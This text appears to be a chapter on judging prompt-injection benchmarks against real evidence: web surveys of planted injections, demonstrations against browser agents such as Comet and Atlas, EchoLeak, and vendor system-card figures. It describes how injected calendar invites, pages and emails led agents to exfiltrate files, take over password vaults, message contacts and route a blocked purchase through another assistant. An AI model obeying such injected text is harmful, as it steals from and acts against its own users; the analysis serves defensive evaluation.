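A designer who has chosen an attacker, a placement and a goal can compare those choices with attacks on real agents. The evidence consists of injected text on public web pages, demonstrations against commercial products, and confirmed harm to users.

Injected text on a public page proves that someone who could write there tried to influence AI systems. It shows the attacker's wording, placement and usually purpose, so it can confirm that a real attacker matches the one a benchmark assumes, but it doesn't show that an agent ever read the text.

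A demonstration shows that an attack can get through a whole product, including filters and approval steps that a benchmark may leave out. But it can't show how often anyone attempts the attack, because the researchers act as both attacker and victim.

Harm counts as confirmed when a user has lost something and records link the loss to injected text that an agent followed. Only this kind of evidence shows that a real attacker succeeded against an unsuspecting victim, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

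### What people have planted on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the April 2026 study whose model tests came up earlier, is mainly a survey of public web pages. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, sites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. Tutorials and articles about prompt injection also contain such phrases, so the researchers grouped the 27,860 matches, reviewed them by hand, and confirmed 12,075 as injections.

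The confirmed texts were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 per million pages and 11 per million hosts. The researchers got another 3,312 texts from two search engines for internet-connected machines and used them to study wording and purpose, but not to estimate prevalence.

The sites' own operators accounted for 80.6% of the texts in the archive, third parties such as employers posting job adverts for 17.6%, and users writing comments or forum posts for 1.8%. Because an operator can put one text on thousands of pages, counting texts can understate how common the outside author assumed by many benchmarks is. Users had planted text on 81 of the 285 hosts, or 28%.

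The next table covers all 15,387 texts. Some have more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Purpose | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Restrict the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
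| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Benchmarks concentrate on theft and unauthorised actions, which are rare here. Making an agent print a set phrase, a goal that seemed artificial in the last section, is common. It is a realistic goal for site owners who want to detect automated visitors, because they can identify an agent when it includes the phrase in a form.

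About 70% of the texts were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code, metadata and server headers. Page styling hid others, so at least 87% in total were invisible to human visitors. An agent that works from screenshots would never read most of them.

The authors also copied from each other or from a common source. 54 templates account for 95% of the texts, and one template appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined collection. There are probably far fewer independent authors than hosts.

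According to the survey, 99% of the texts directly order the model to abandon its task. This figure is high partly because most of the search phrases were orders of that kind. A false statement about the size of a refund, like those in the task-tampering tests, would contain none of these phrases. The researchers therefore describe their count as a lower bound on explicit injections in text.

### Two industry searches

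Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers matched known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. Text on one site was written to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few texts were written to steal data, and several sites had commands meant to delete files on the machine of anyone using an AI assistant. Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

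The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. Its findings also aren't independent of the academic survey's, since both used Common Crawl.

In the same week of April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten cases from live websites. Four of the injections were in code comments, four were in text hidden by styling or similar means, one was in metadata and one was visible. The goals included a $5,000 PayPal payment, a donation through a payment link, the theft of an access key and the deletion of files.

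Sewani concludes that every case follows a sequence ending in a real action by an agent, but the published evidence is the code of ten pages, with no record of any agent obeying it. Some cases also look less serious than their labels. The text used to request an access key also contains the word "flag", the usual term for the prize in a hacking contest, and another case includes the developer's note "AI funnies". Sewani interprets that note as a disguise, but it could equally mean that the case was a joke.

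Sewani also calls hidden redirects one of the most widely deployed patterns. The academic survey found a very similar template 1,262 times, all on one host. Sewani argues that templates shared between sites suggest organised tooling, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Text addressed to AI agents can also be protective. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on web injections by telling agents not to follow the examples in it. Counting every passage addressed to agents as an attack would overstate the number of attackers.

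### Whether the planted texts work

The academic survey included a test of 100 of its collected texts. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and checked each answer by hand. The models followed the planted text in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Closed-source models did so in 5 of 800 runs.

Some attacks failed for reasons other than the model resisting them. Errors, mostly caused by pages too long for the model, ended 20.3% of the runs in which models received HTML and 25.8% of those in which they received the raw server response, which includes the headers. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

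The 1.6% is a useful measure of how often unsophisticated text redirects a summary. It isn't comparable with the success rates of agent benchmarks, because these models had no tools and couldn't have sent money or files even if they had obeyed. The people who wrote the planted texts also hadn't adapted them to these models, whereas the strongest benchmark attacks result from repeated testing on a target.

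### Demonstrations against five vendors' browser agents

The security company Zenity attacked OpenAI's Atlas, Google's Gemini in Chrome, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Perplexity's Comet. It presented the work at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026, after disclosing the attacks on Comet in March. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports more than 20 security issues in total.

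In the Comet case, the attacker needed only to send the user a calendar invitation. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the invitation showed normal meeting details, with the injected text much further down. When the user asked Comet to handle the appointment, the agent opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to an outside server. A second attack, delivered the same way, took over the user's account with the password manager 1Password. The 1Password browser extension stays unlocked for up to eight hours by default, so the agent could open the vault without a password.

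The researchers had first extracted Comet's system prompt and written the injected text to suit it. This supports the earlier advice to assume that an attacker knows anything that is the same for every customer.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) calls the file theft "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click on anything hostile. The user does have to give the agent a task that involves the invitation, so exposure in deployment is uncertain. Someone who answers invitations personally would be safe from this attack. Perplexity fixed the problem before the disclosure, and Comet can no longer open local files.

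In the Atlas case, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on the social network X, and the linked page contained instructions for the agent. According to Gulf News, Atlas then opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp account and messaged every contact, asking them to sign up too. The attacker needed a web page, a post that the user would act on and a user with WhatsApp open in the browser. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI said that updates that year had strengthened Atlas's protections.

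In another test, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon. The researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to make the purchase instead, and Rufus did. A benchmark that simulates the shop without its assistant would have recorded the attack as a failure.

SC Media (2026) also reports that Claude sent phishing emails, Gemini deleted servers the user rented from Amazon, and a calendar invitation led Copilot to a website that ran malware. Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported. The other vendors said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, already knew about them or didn't consider them worth fixing.

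SC Media reports that Gemini in Chrome did best, while Gulf News reports that Atlas did. Neither gives the number of attempts or a success rate, so the demonstrations can't show which report is right.

### What an injection could reach if it worked

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), a University of Washington study of seven browsers, examined whether an agent could get around the same-origin policy on an attacker's behalf. This policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading or changing another's content.

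In four of the browsers (Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet), the agent could read frames from other websites and enter text into a page. A hostile advertisement could use these two abilities to make the agent copy the surrounding page into a form the advertiser controls. A hostile page could attack a frame inside it in the same way, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that frames from other sites now rarely contain private information.

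The attack succeeded only on Atlas, where it worked in both directions. The user's request told the agent to do what the page instructed, which made it likely to follow the injected text. The result shows that Atlas's design didn't block the theft, but not how often Atlas would obey an injection while summarising a page. The agents in the other three browsers refused a similar request.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full injection attack, and Anthropic and Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper appeared. Mozilla's response is unclear, because the paper lists Firefox as not having replied, while the project page lists it both as not having replied and as having declined.

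### An email case with an official advisory

EchoLeak, a well-known flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider extract a company's internal data by sending an employee one email, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with the company's own documents. The injected text made Copilot put internal data into the address of an image, and loading the image sent the data out.

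Microsoft published an advisory in June 2025 (CVE-2025-32711), fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. The advisory is stronger evidence than a press account of a demonstration because Microsoft itself confirmed the flaw. Outsiders can't check the statement about customers because it depends on Microsoft's records.

### How the cases compare with benchmark assumptions

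The table sets these cases beside a typical benchmark of the kind described in earlier sections.

| Case | Surface | Attacker's knowledge | Exposure | Timing | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benchmark | Email, comment, web page or other tool reply | Varies; often a stock text | Nearly certain | Same run | Unauthorised action unrelated to the user's task |
| Texts on the public web | Mostly parts of a page that visitors can't see | Usually nothing about the particular agent | Depends on which agents visit | Same reading | Disrupt, deter or detect AI systems |
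| Comet | Calendar invitation | The agent's system prompt | Once the user delegates the invitation | Same task | Steal files or passwords |
| Atlas and WhatsApp | Page linked from a post on X | The likely request and how the filters work | Once the user asks the agent to use the link | Same task | Message all contacts |
| Atlas and the same-origin policy | Web page or embedded frame | The exact request | Certain | Same task | Copy another site's content |
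| EchoLeak | Email | How Copilot handles links and images | When a search retrieves the email | A later question | Steal internal data |

The surfaces match well. Attackers can write to emails, calendar invitations and web pages, and benchmarks cover all of them.

The demonstrations agree most closely with the benchmarks on exposure, but this isn't independent support for the benchmarks. The researchers typed the request that led the agent to the injected text. This is the same favourable assumption that benchmark designers make, so the demonstrations don't show that ordinary users would make that request. EchoLeak is the exception, because Copilot had to find the email through a search, but the researchers could still choose a question that would retrieve it.

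In a benchmark that uses a stock injection text, the attacker knows more about the target than most people who plant injections on web pages, since they write for any AI that happens to visit. But this attacker knows much less than the researchers who studied Comet's prompt and Atlas's filters. A low success rate with stock text could therefore be realistic for the open web and still badly understate what a skilled attacker could do to one product.

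The goals in the demonstrations depended on accounts the user was already logged in to. A benchmark limited to one simulated website can't reproduce an attack that starts on X and ends in WhatsApp. Covering such attacks requires several connected services with realistic permissions.

There is less evidence here for delayed attacks. A later question triggers EchoLeak, but none of the product cases in the table involves a false memory that affects another session. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Gemini and Comet used information from earlier pages in later answers. This makes such an attack possible in those products, though the researchers didn't carry one out.

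### What the surveys and demonstrations miss

Web archives don't contain private email, shared documents, company chats or most pages behind a login, which is where many benchmarks place their injections. A site can also show an injection only to visitors it identifies as AI agents and send the archive's crawler a clean page. An attacker targeting one company has good reason to use these less public routes. The 13 attempted data thefts in the academic survey are therefore weak evidence about theft by email.

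Demonstrations have the opposite bias because conferences and news sites select successes, and security companies have a commercial interest in publicising them. A researcher who fails 500 times and succeeds once can give a convincing demonstration. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study is more informative in this respect because it also lists the browsers in which the attack didn't work.

Vendors also influence what becomes public. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks but doesn't name the products, because the affected vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests or find out whether the vendors fixed the flaws.

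### Looking for confirmed harm

None of the surveys or demonstrations above identifies a user who lost money or data to a real attacker. Incident databases need careful reading because their entries may not identify a victim either. *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes Zenity's findings as causing significant harm to users. The summary is AI-generated and names no victim, so counting it as a confirmed loss would mean treating a demonstration as a real attack.

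Zenity also mentions an active campaign involving malicious skills, like those in the OpenClaw tests, and says it found dozens more harmful or dangerous skills in public registries. The campaign suggests that real attackers do take the tool provider's position, but finding a malicious skill in a registry doesn't show that anyone lost data.

A lack of reported victims can mean that few attackers are trying prompt injection. Google argues that criminals weigh costs against benefits, and that in the past injections were hard to write and agents were too unreliable to carry out harmful actions. An attacker who can already trick people with phishing may see no reason to switch.

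Poor detection could also explain the lack of reports. Comet returned the expected answer while it was sending out files, much as the agent in the link-preview tests usually did. A victim may learn of the theft weeks later and not connect it to the agent. If 100 attacks succeeded and each had an independent 1% chance of being publicly reported, the chance of no reports would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An absence of reports therefore rules out very frequent harm only if someone would have noticed the harm.

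Today's crude texts also don't limit what attackers will do later. The academic survey's researchers checked copies of the affected pages from a year earlier, and 65.8% of those available already contained injected text. The text stays online while the agents that read it gain new abilities. A command to delete files has no effect on a system that only summarises pages, but it could do damage if a later agent with terminal access reads the page and obeys.

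Attackers can also improve the wording quickly, as the AutoDojo tests showed. A designer can easily test each new version of an agent against the least skilled attackers by replaying texts collected from the web. To test it against more capable attackers, the designer still has to write attacks that nobody has yet found in the wild.

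## Reporting a result and judging one reported by others

Readers can't apply a published success rate to their own agent without knowing the choices made in the test. A one-page form can record those choices. The last column below shows the form filled in for an invented test of a bookshop's support assistant, which answers customers' emails, opens attachments when it needs them and can issue refunds.

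| Item | What to state | Invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Outside author, site owner or tool provider, and what the access costs | Outside author with an email address and one past order |
| Surfaces and slots | Each place the injected text can go, and who can normally write there | The text of a PDF that a customer attaches |
| Position | Start, middle or end, how the designer chose it, and whether the original content stays | End of the PDF, after an intact receipt; same position in every run |
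| Knowledge | User task, private data, tools, model, defences | Knows the product, its filter and that it handles refunds; no private data |
| Attempts | Practice and live attempts separately, and whether the text may change | 500 practice attempts on the attacker's own copy, then one live email per case |
| Exposure | Runs in which the text entered the context, out of all runs | 300 of 400 (75%) |
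| Timing | When the text can act, and what the agent keeps between sessions | Same run; the agent keeps no memory |
| Goal | The harmful outcome and how the test detects it | A £40 refund on an ineligible order; code reads the payment record |
| Permissions and confirmations | What the agent may do alone and what needs approval | Refunds up to £50 alone; staff approve larger ones |
| Agent version | Model, settings, prompts, tools, surrounding software, date | Named model at medium effort, prompt version 12, 3 November |
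| Defences | Each one, and whether it was on | Filter on attachments, on |
| Results | Successes over all runs and over exposed runs | 24 of 400 (6%); 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Baselines | User tasks completed with and without the attack, and how often the harm occurs without it | 91% without, 89% with; no wrongful refunds in 400 clean runs |

*Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, from the newsletter tairc, asks for a longer record of the system that also covers network access, secrets handling and monitoring. It accepts that some of this may be confidential but argues that the record must still exist, because nobody can interpret or reproduce the result without it. A firm could publish the short form and keep the rest for auditors.

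Exposure is easy to record if the designer plans for it. Wang and Zhang put a unique token in the injected text and tracked it through four stages (exposed, persisted, relayed and executed) over 950 runs. A designer can use a log of these stages to fill in the exposure row and see where failed attacks stopped.

### The injection tests in the Beam report

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan, which also ran the red-teaming competition, to test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker. Gray Swan collected 85 recorded runs of coding agents and personal agents and chose a place in each for the injected text. That place had to be reasonably accessible to arbitrary outsiders and able to hold text of any length.

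Each run also had an attacker's goal that the agent could achieve in one turn. Gray Swan replayed the run from the injection point with text that Shade wrote, and Beam continued the run from there. Shade could make up to 200 attempts per scenario.

| Choice | Likely effect on the rate, relative to a deployed agent |
|---|---|
| Replay from the injection point | Raises it, because exposure is certain |
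| Only places that outsiders can reach | Removes a common cause of inflation |
| Only places that hold text of any length | Raises it, because short fields such as subject lines drop out |
| Goals achievable in one turn | Raises it for the chosen goals, but leaves out long and delayed attacks |
| Up to 200 attempts | Raises the share of scenarios with a success |
| Attacker trained against Claude models | Probably lowers it for Beam |
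| Earlier steps taken by another model | Unclear |

The rule about outsiders addresses a fault in many older benchmarks. However, Reflection doesn't list the injection locations, so readers can't check what access Gray Swan considered reasonable.

The replay gives every model the same starting point, but that starting point includes decisions the model might not have made. Reflection warns that "replaying a trajectory on a different target model can produce unexpected behavior". Beam might abandon a plan that it would never have chosen, or continue it with less scrutiny than it would give its own plan. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) uses an idea similar to replay, "threat snapshots", which isolate the moment when a model is vulnerable so that testers don't have to model the complete agent.

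Reflection also cautions that the attacker was trained against Claude models, so readers should be careful when comparing models. An attacker trained against Beam would probably do better against Beam, but the difference may be modest, because many attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition described earlier also worked on other models.

Reflection charts the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. The two can differ widely. If exactly one of 200 attempts succeeded in each of the 85 scenarios, the first measure would be 0.5% and the second 100%. According to Reflection's written summary, which covers injection together with three other kinds of test, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. A firm that faces patient attackers should give more weight to the second finding.

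The description omits the agents' permissions, any confirmation steps and the results of replays without an injection. It also leaves unclear whether Beam had Reflection's own protective prompt, since the runs used Gray Swan's agent software or OpenClaw. Testing continued throughout Beam's development, and if the same scenarios guided its training, the final rates would understate the risk from new scenarios.

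Reflection's two internal tests were milder. They used versions of AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, inside Mirror, the company's agent software. Every run used the fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo. With no protective prompt, the attack succeeded against Beam in 3.1% of 949 runs in the AgentDojo test and 3.6% of 560 runs in the AgentDyn test. A short policy telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool outputs lowered these rates to 0.3% and 0.0%.

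Reflection makes clear that these figures don't measure robustness to attackers who adapt. The figures may also overstate resistance, because Mirror cuts tool outputs to 2,000 characters, and any run in which the cut removed the injected text counted as resistance. Reflection publishes no exposure count, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

### Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's own report on a model's abilities and safety. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did "similarly or better" compared with Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. The next sentence warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) simply describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5, which is a stronger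 claim than the summary's.

The summary's comparison gives no rates, so its meaning depends on how well Opus 5 did. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the figures from a general injection benchmark. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

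Fifteen independent attempts at 0.2% each would succeed at least once about 3.0% of the time, so the attempts were probably not independent here either. A firm therefore shouldn't use the single-attempt rate to predict the result of 1,000 attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a user might meet, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result is impressive, but it isn't enough to call the problem solved.

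System cards for earlier models show how much results depend on the surface tested, the number of attempts and the safeguards. The technology news site VentureBeat reports the browser results for Opus 4.8, and an earlier article there covers Opus 4.6, including tests of the agent using a graphical interface.

| Model and surface | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
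| Opus 4.8, browser, thinking on | Average per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, thinking on | 1 | 17.8% | Not in the article |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, thinking on | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | Not needed |

Someone who quoted only the coding result would badly misjudge an agent that operates a desktop. Results also depend on the settings. With thinking off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in any of the 129 browser environments. That result can't apply to Opus 5.5, because users can't switch off its thinking (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026).

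The rates also can't be read as a trend over time. In an earlier post about its browser extension, Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The tests probably changed between that post and the Opus 4.8 card, since within the card the rate fell with each generation of generally available models. The difference between 8.0% and Opus 4.8's 31.5% is therefore not good evidence that the newer model was four times as vulnerable.

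The earlier post is unusually clear about its denominator. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and counted successes as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered. This success rate is conditional on encountering an attack, so a buyer would still need to know how often that happens in ordinary use.

The summary of the Opus 5.5 card also describes agent tests of the model in Claude Code and computer use, run without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Those safeguards could lower the risk in Anthropic's own products. A company that builds its own agent on the model has to find out which safeguards it gets, and whether they include the new classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run.

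Comparing developers is harder still. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection on one surface, connectors, using attacks OpenAI already knew about. It reports a robustness score, where higher is better, so a hurried reader could mistake a good score for a bad one.

### PromptArmor's FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ranks 22 models by how often attacks succeed on business tasks, from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor works on AI security and the risks of AI vendors, so alarming results may help it win customers. Model developers have the opposite incentive, so their figures are worth comparing with PromptArmor's.

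The most prominent claim is that FrontierBreach achieves the leading attack success rates on frontier models from every provider. Its rates exceed those in the benchmark that Schneier quotes: 10.0% compared with 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, and 33.3% compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the near-target attacks by Gong and colleagues reached almost the same rate on GPT-5.6 Sol, 32.4% with three attempts. The tests also differ in their goals and numbers of attempts, and without a common set-up, their rates are weak evidence that any one attack is "leading".

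PromptArmor also claims that existing benchmarks rely on simplified scenarios and outdated attacks that fail on frontier models. This is a fair criticism of stock attack texts but too broad a description of the field. The attack by Xu and colleagues, in which a site first gives real help, usually succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.5.

The claim to test real business work is partly justified. The tasks come from GDPval, a public set of professional tasks, and the attacks are modelled on attack chains that PromptArmor's threat team found. But a synthetic pipeline combines them, so for each case a reader should check who could have put the attack text in the file and whether the agent would have the permissions the attack needs.

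The leaderboard describes its rates as "k=5" with a 95% confidence interval. This could mean 42 cases with five runs each, or 210 cases in which the attack had five chances. Both would fit the rates, which all match a whole number of successes out of 210 to the nearest tenth of a percentage point.

The difference matters for Beam's rate of 72.9%, which has a stated uncertainty of 6.3 points. If there were 42 cases, the uncertainty could be as large as about 13 points, because repeated runs of the same case would tend to give the same result. If a case counted as broken after one success in five runs, the average rate for a single run could be anywhere from 14.6% (one success in each broken case) to 72.9% (five in each).

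Although the leaderboard states that all models ran at medium effort, it also omits which approval steps the agents had and how many of the original tasks each model completed. A model that gave up early on long tasks could therefore rank well.

The next table compares FrontierBreach with Reflection's fixed attack on its version of AgentDojo, without the protective prompt.

| Model | Reflection's fixed attack | FrontierBreach |
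|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 72.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 30.5% |
| Inkling | 43.4% | 39.0% |

Beam looks far safer than Inkling in one test and far more vulnerable in the other. This may be because newer models have learned to recognise AgentDojo's well-known stock attack without becoming equally resistant to others. But the tests also differ in their tasks, software and possibly number of attempts, so the table can't show which difference caused the reversal. Neither figure alone is a sound basis for choosing between the two models.

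### From a conditional rate to a range for one deployment

A firm that knows the conditional success rate can estimate its own risk by measuring its exposure. It can then vary the factors it is unsure about and report the lowest and highest estimates. The bookshop in the invented test can do this for its support inbox.

The test's 75% exposure rate came from emails the designer chose because their attachments mattered. To measure exposure in ordinary work, the shop adds a harmless marker to the attachments of 300 typical emails. The marker enters the context for 120 of the emails, or 40%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 46%.

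The conditional rate for a practised attacker was 24 out of 300, or 8%, with an interval of 5.4% to 11.6%. The shop doesn't know how skilled its attackers will be, so it also tries a stock text, which succeeds in 3 of 300 exposed runs. Multiplying the two low ends and then the two high ends gives cautious bounds:

| Attacker | Exposure | Success if exposed | Success per hostile email |
|---|---|---|---|
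| Uses a stock text | 35% to 46% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 0.1% to 1.3% |
| Practised on their own copy | 35% to 46% | 5.4% to 11.6% | 1.9% to 5.3% |

The shop should report a range of 0.1% to 5.3% per hostile email and state that most of its width comes from not knowing the attacker's skill. Collecting more runs would narrow the range in each row but wouldn't show which row applies.

If the shop expects between 10 and 50 hostile emails a year, the expected number of wrongful refunds is between about 0.01 and 2.7 a year. This holds even if the attempts aren't independent, because expected numbers add up. At £40 per refund, the upper figure is a loss of just over £100 a year, which the shop may well accept. If the agent could issue refunds of £5,000, the same range would justify an approval step.

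If the assistant opens attachments mainly in refund disputes, where another refund seems natural, the shop should calculate a result for each type of request and weight the results by how common each type is.

Some published figures can't be converted this way. Reflection's 3.1% for Beam covers all runs and comes without an exposure count. Exposure can't exceed 100%, so the conditional rate in that test must be at least 3.1%, but the data don't give a useful upper limit. Anthropic's browser figures count only encountered attacks, but the shop can't use them either, because a support inbox is a different surface with different tools.

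When one factor is missing, the range of possible risk is much wider. If the firm has a measured exposure of 40% but no suitable conditional rate, the risk per hostile email could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. If it has a suitable conditional rate of 8% but no exposure measurement, the risk is between 0% and 8%. If both are missing, the firm has no basis for a number and should run its own test.

### Signs of trouble

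A reader can find several serious faults quickly, often without any knowledge of the attacks:

- The report gives no exposure count. A low rate may then mean only that the agent rarely opened the right file.
- The slots include places no outsider could write to, although the report presents the result as the risk from strangers. The original Agent Security Bench was an extreme case, because its code added the attacker's tool to the agent's plan.
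- There is no baseline without an attack. In the OpenClaw tests, agents sometimes took the harmful action even with clean files, so the full rate would have overstated the effect of the poisoning.
- The agent has a low attack success rate but fails its own tasks. Nemotron 3 Ultra's 1.2% in Reflection's first test looks better than Beam's 3.1%, but it completed only 60.8% of the user tasks without an attack, compared with Beam's 87.6%. Reflection warns about this in a footnote.

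A defence can cause the last fault even when the model is capable. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, which discards any email or document it flags, along with the data the agent needs. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than another defence, but the agent completed only 16.19% of the user's tasks.

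The same article gives a reason to be wary of reports that cite thousands of successful attacks against an agent. Researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions on three new attacks. In the worst case, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, while the version trained on the smaller one failed on 11.

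The researchers attribute the gap partly to the tools rewording the same few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, and they had picked tasks that simple attacks could already break, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of their four set-ups. A developer that cites the number of attacks tested should therefore also report how many different techniques those attacks use.
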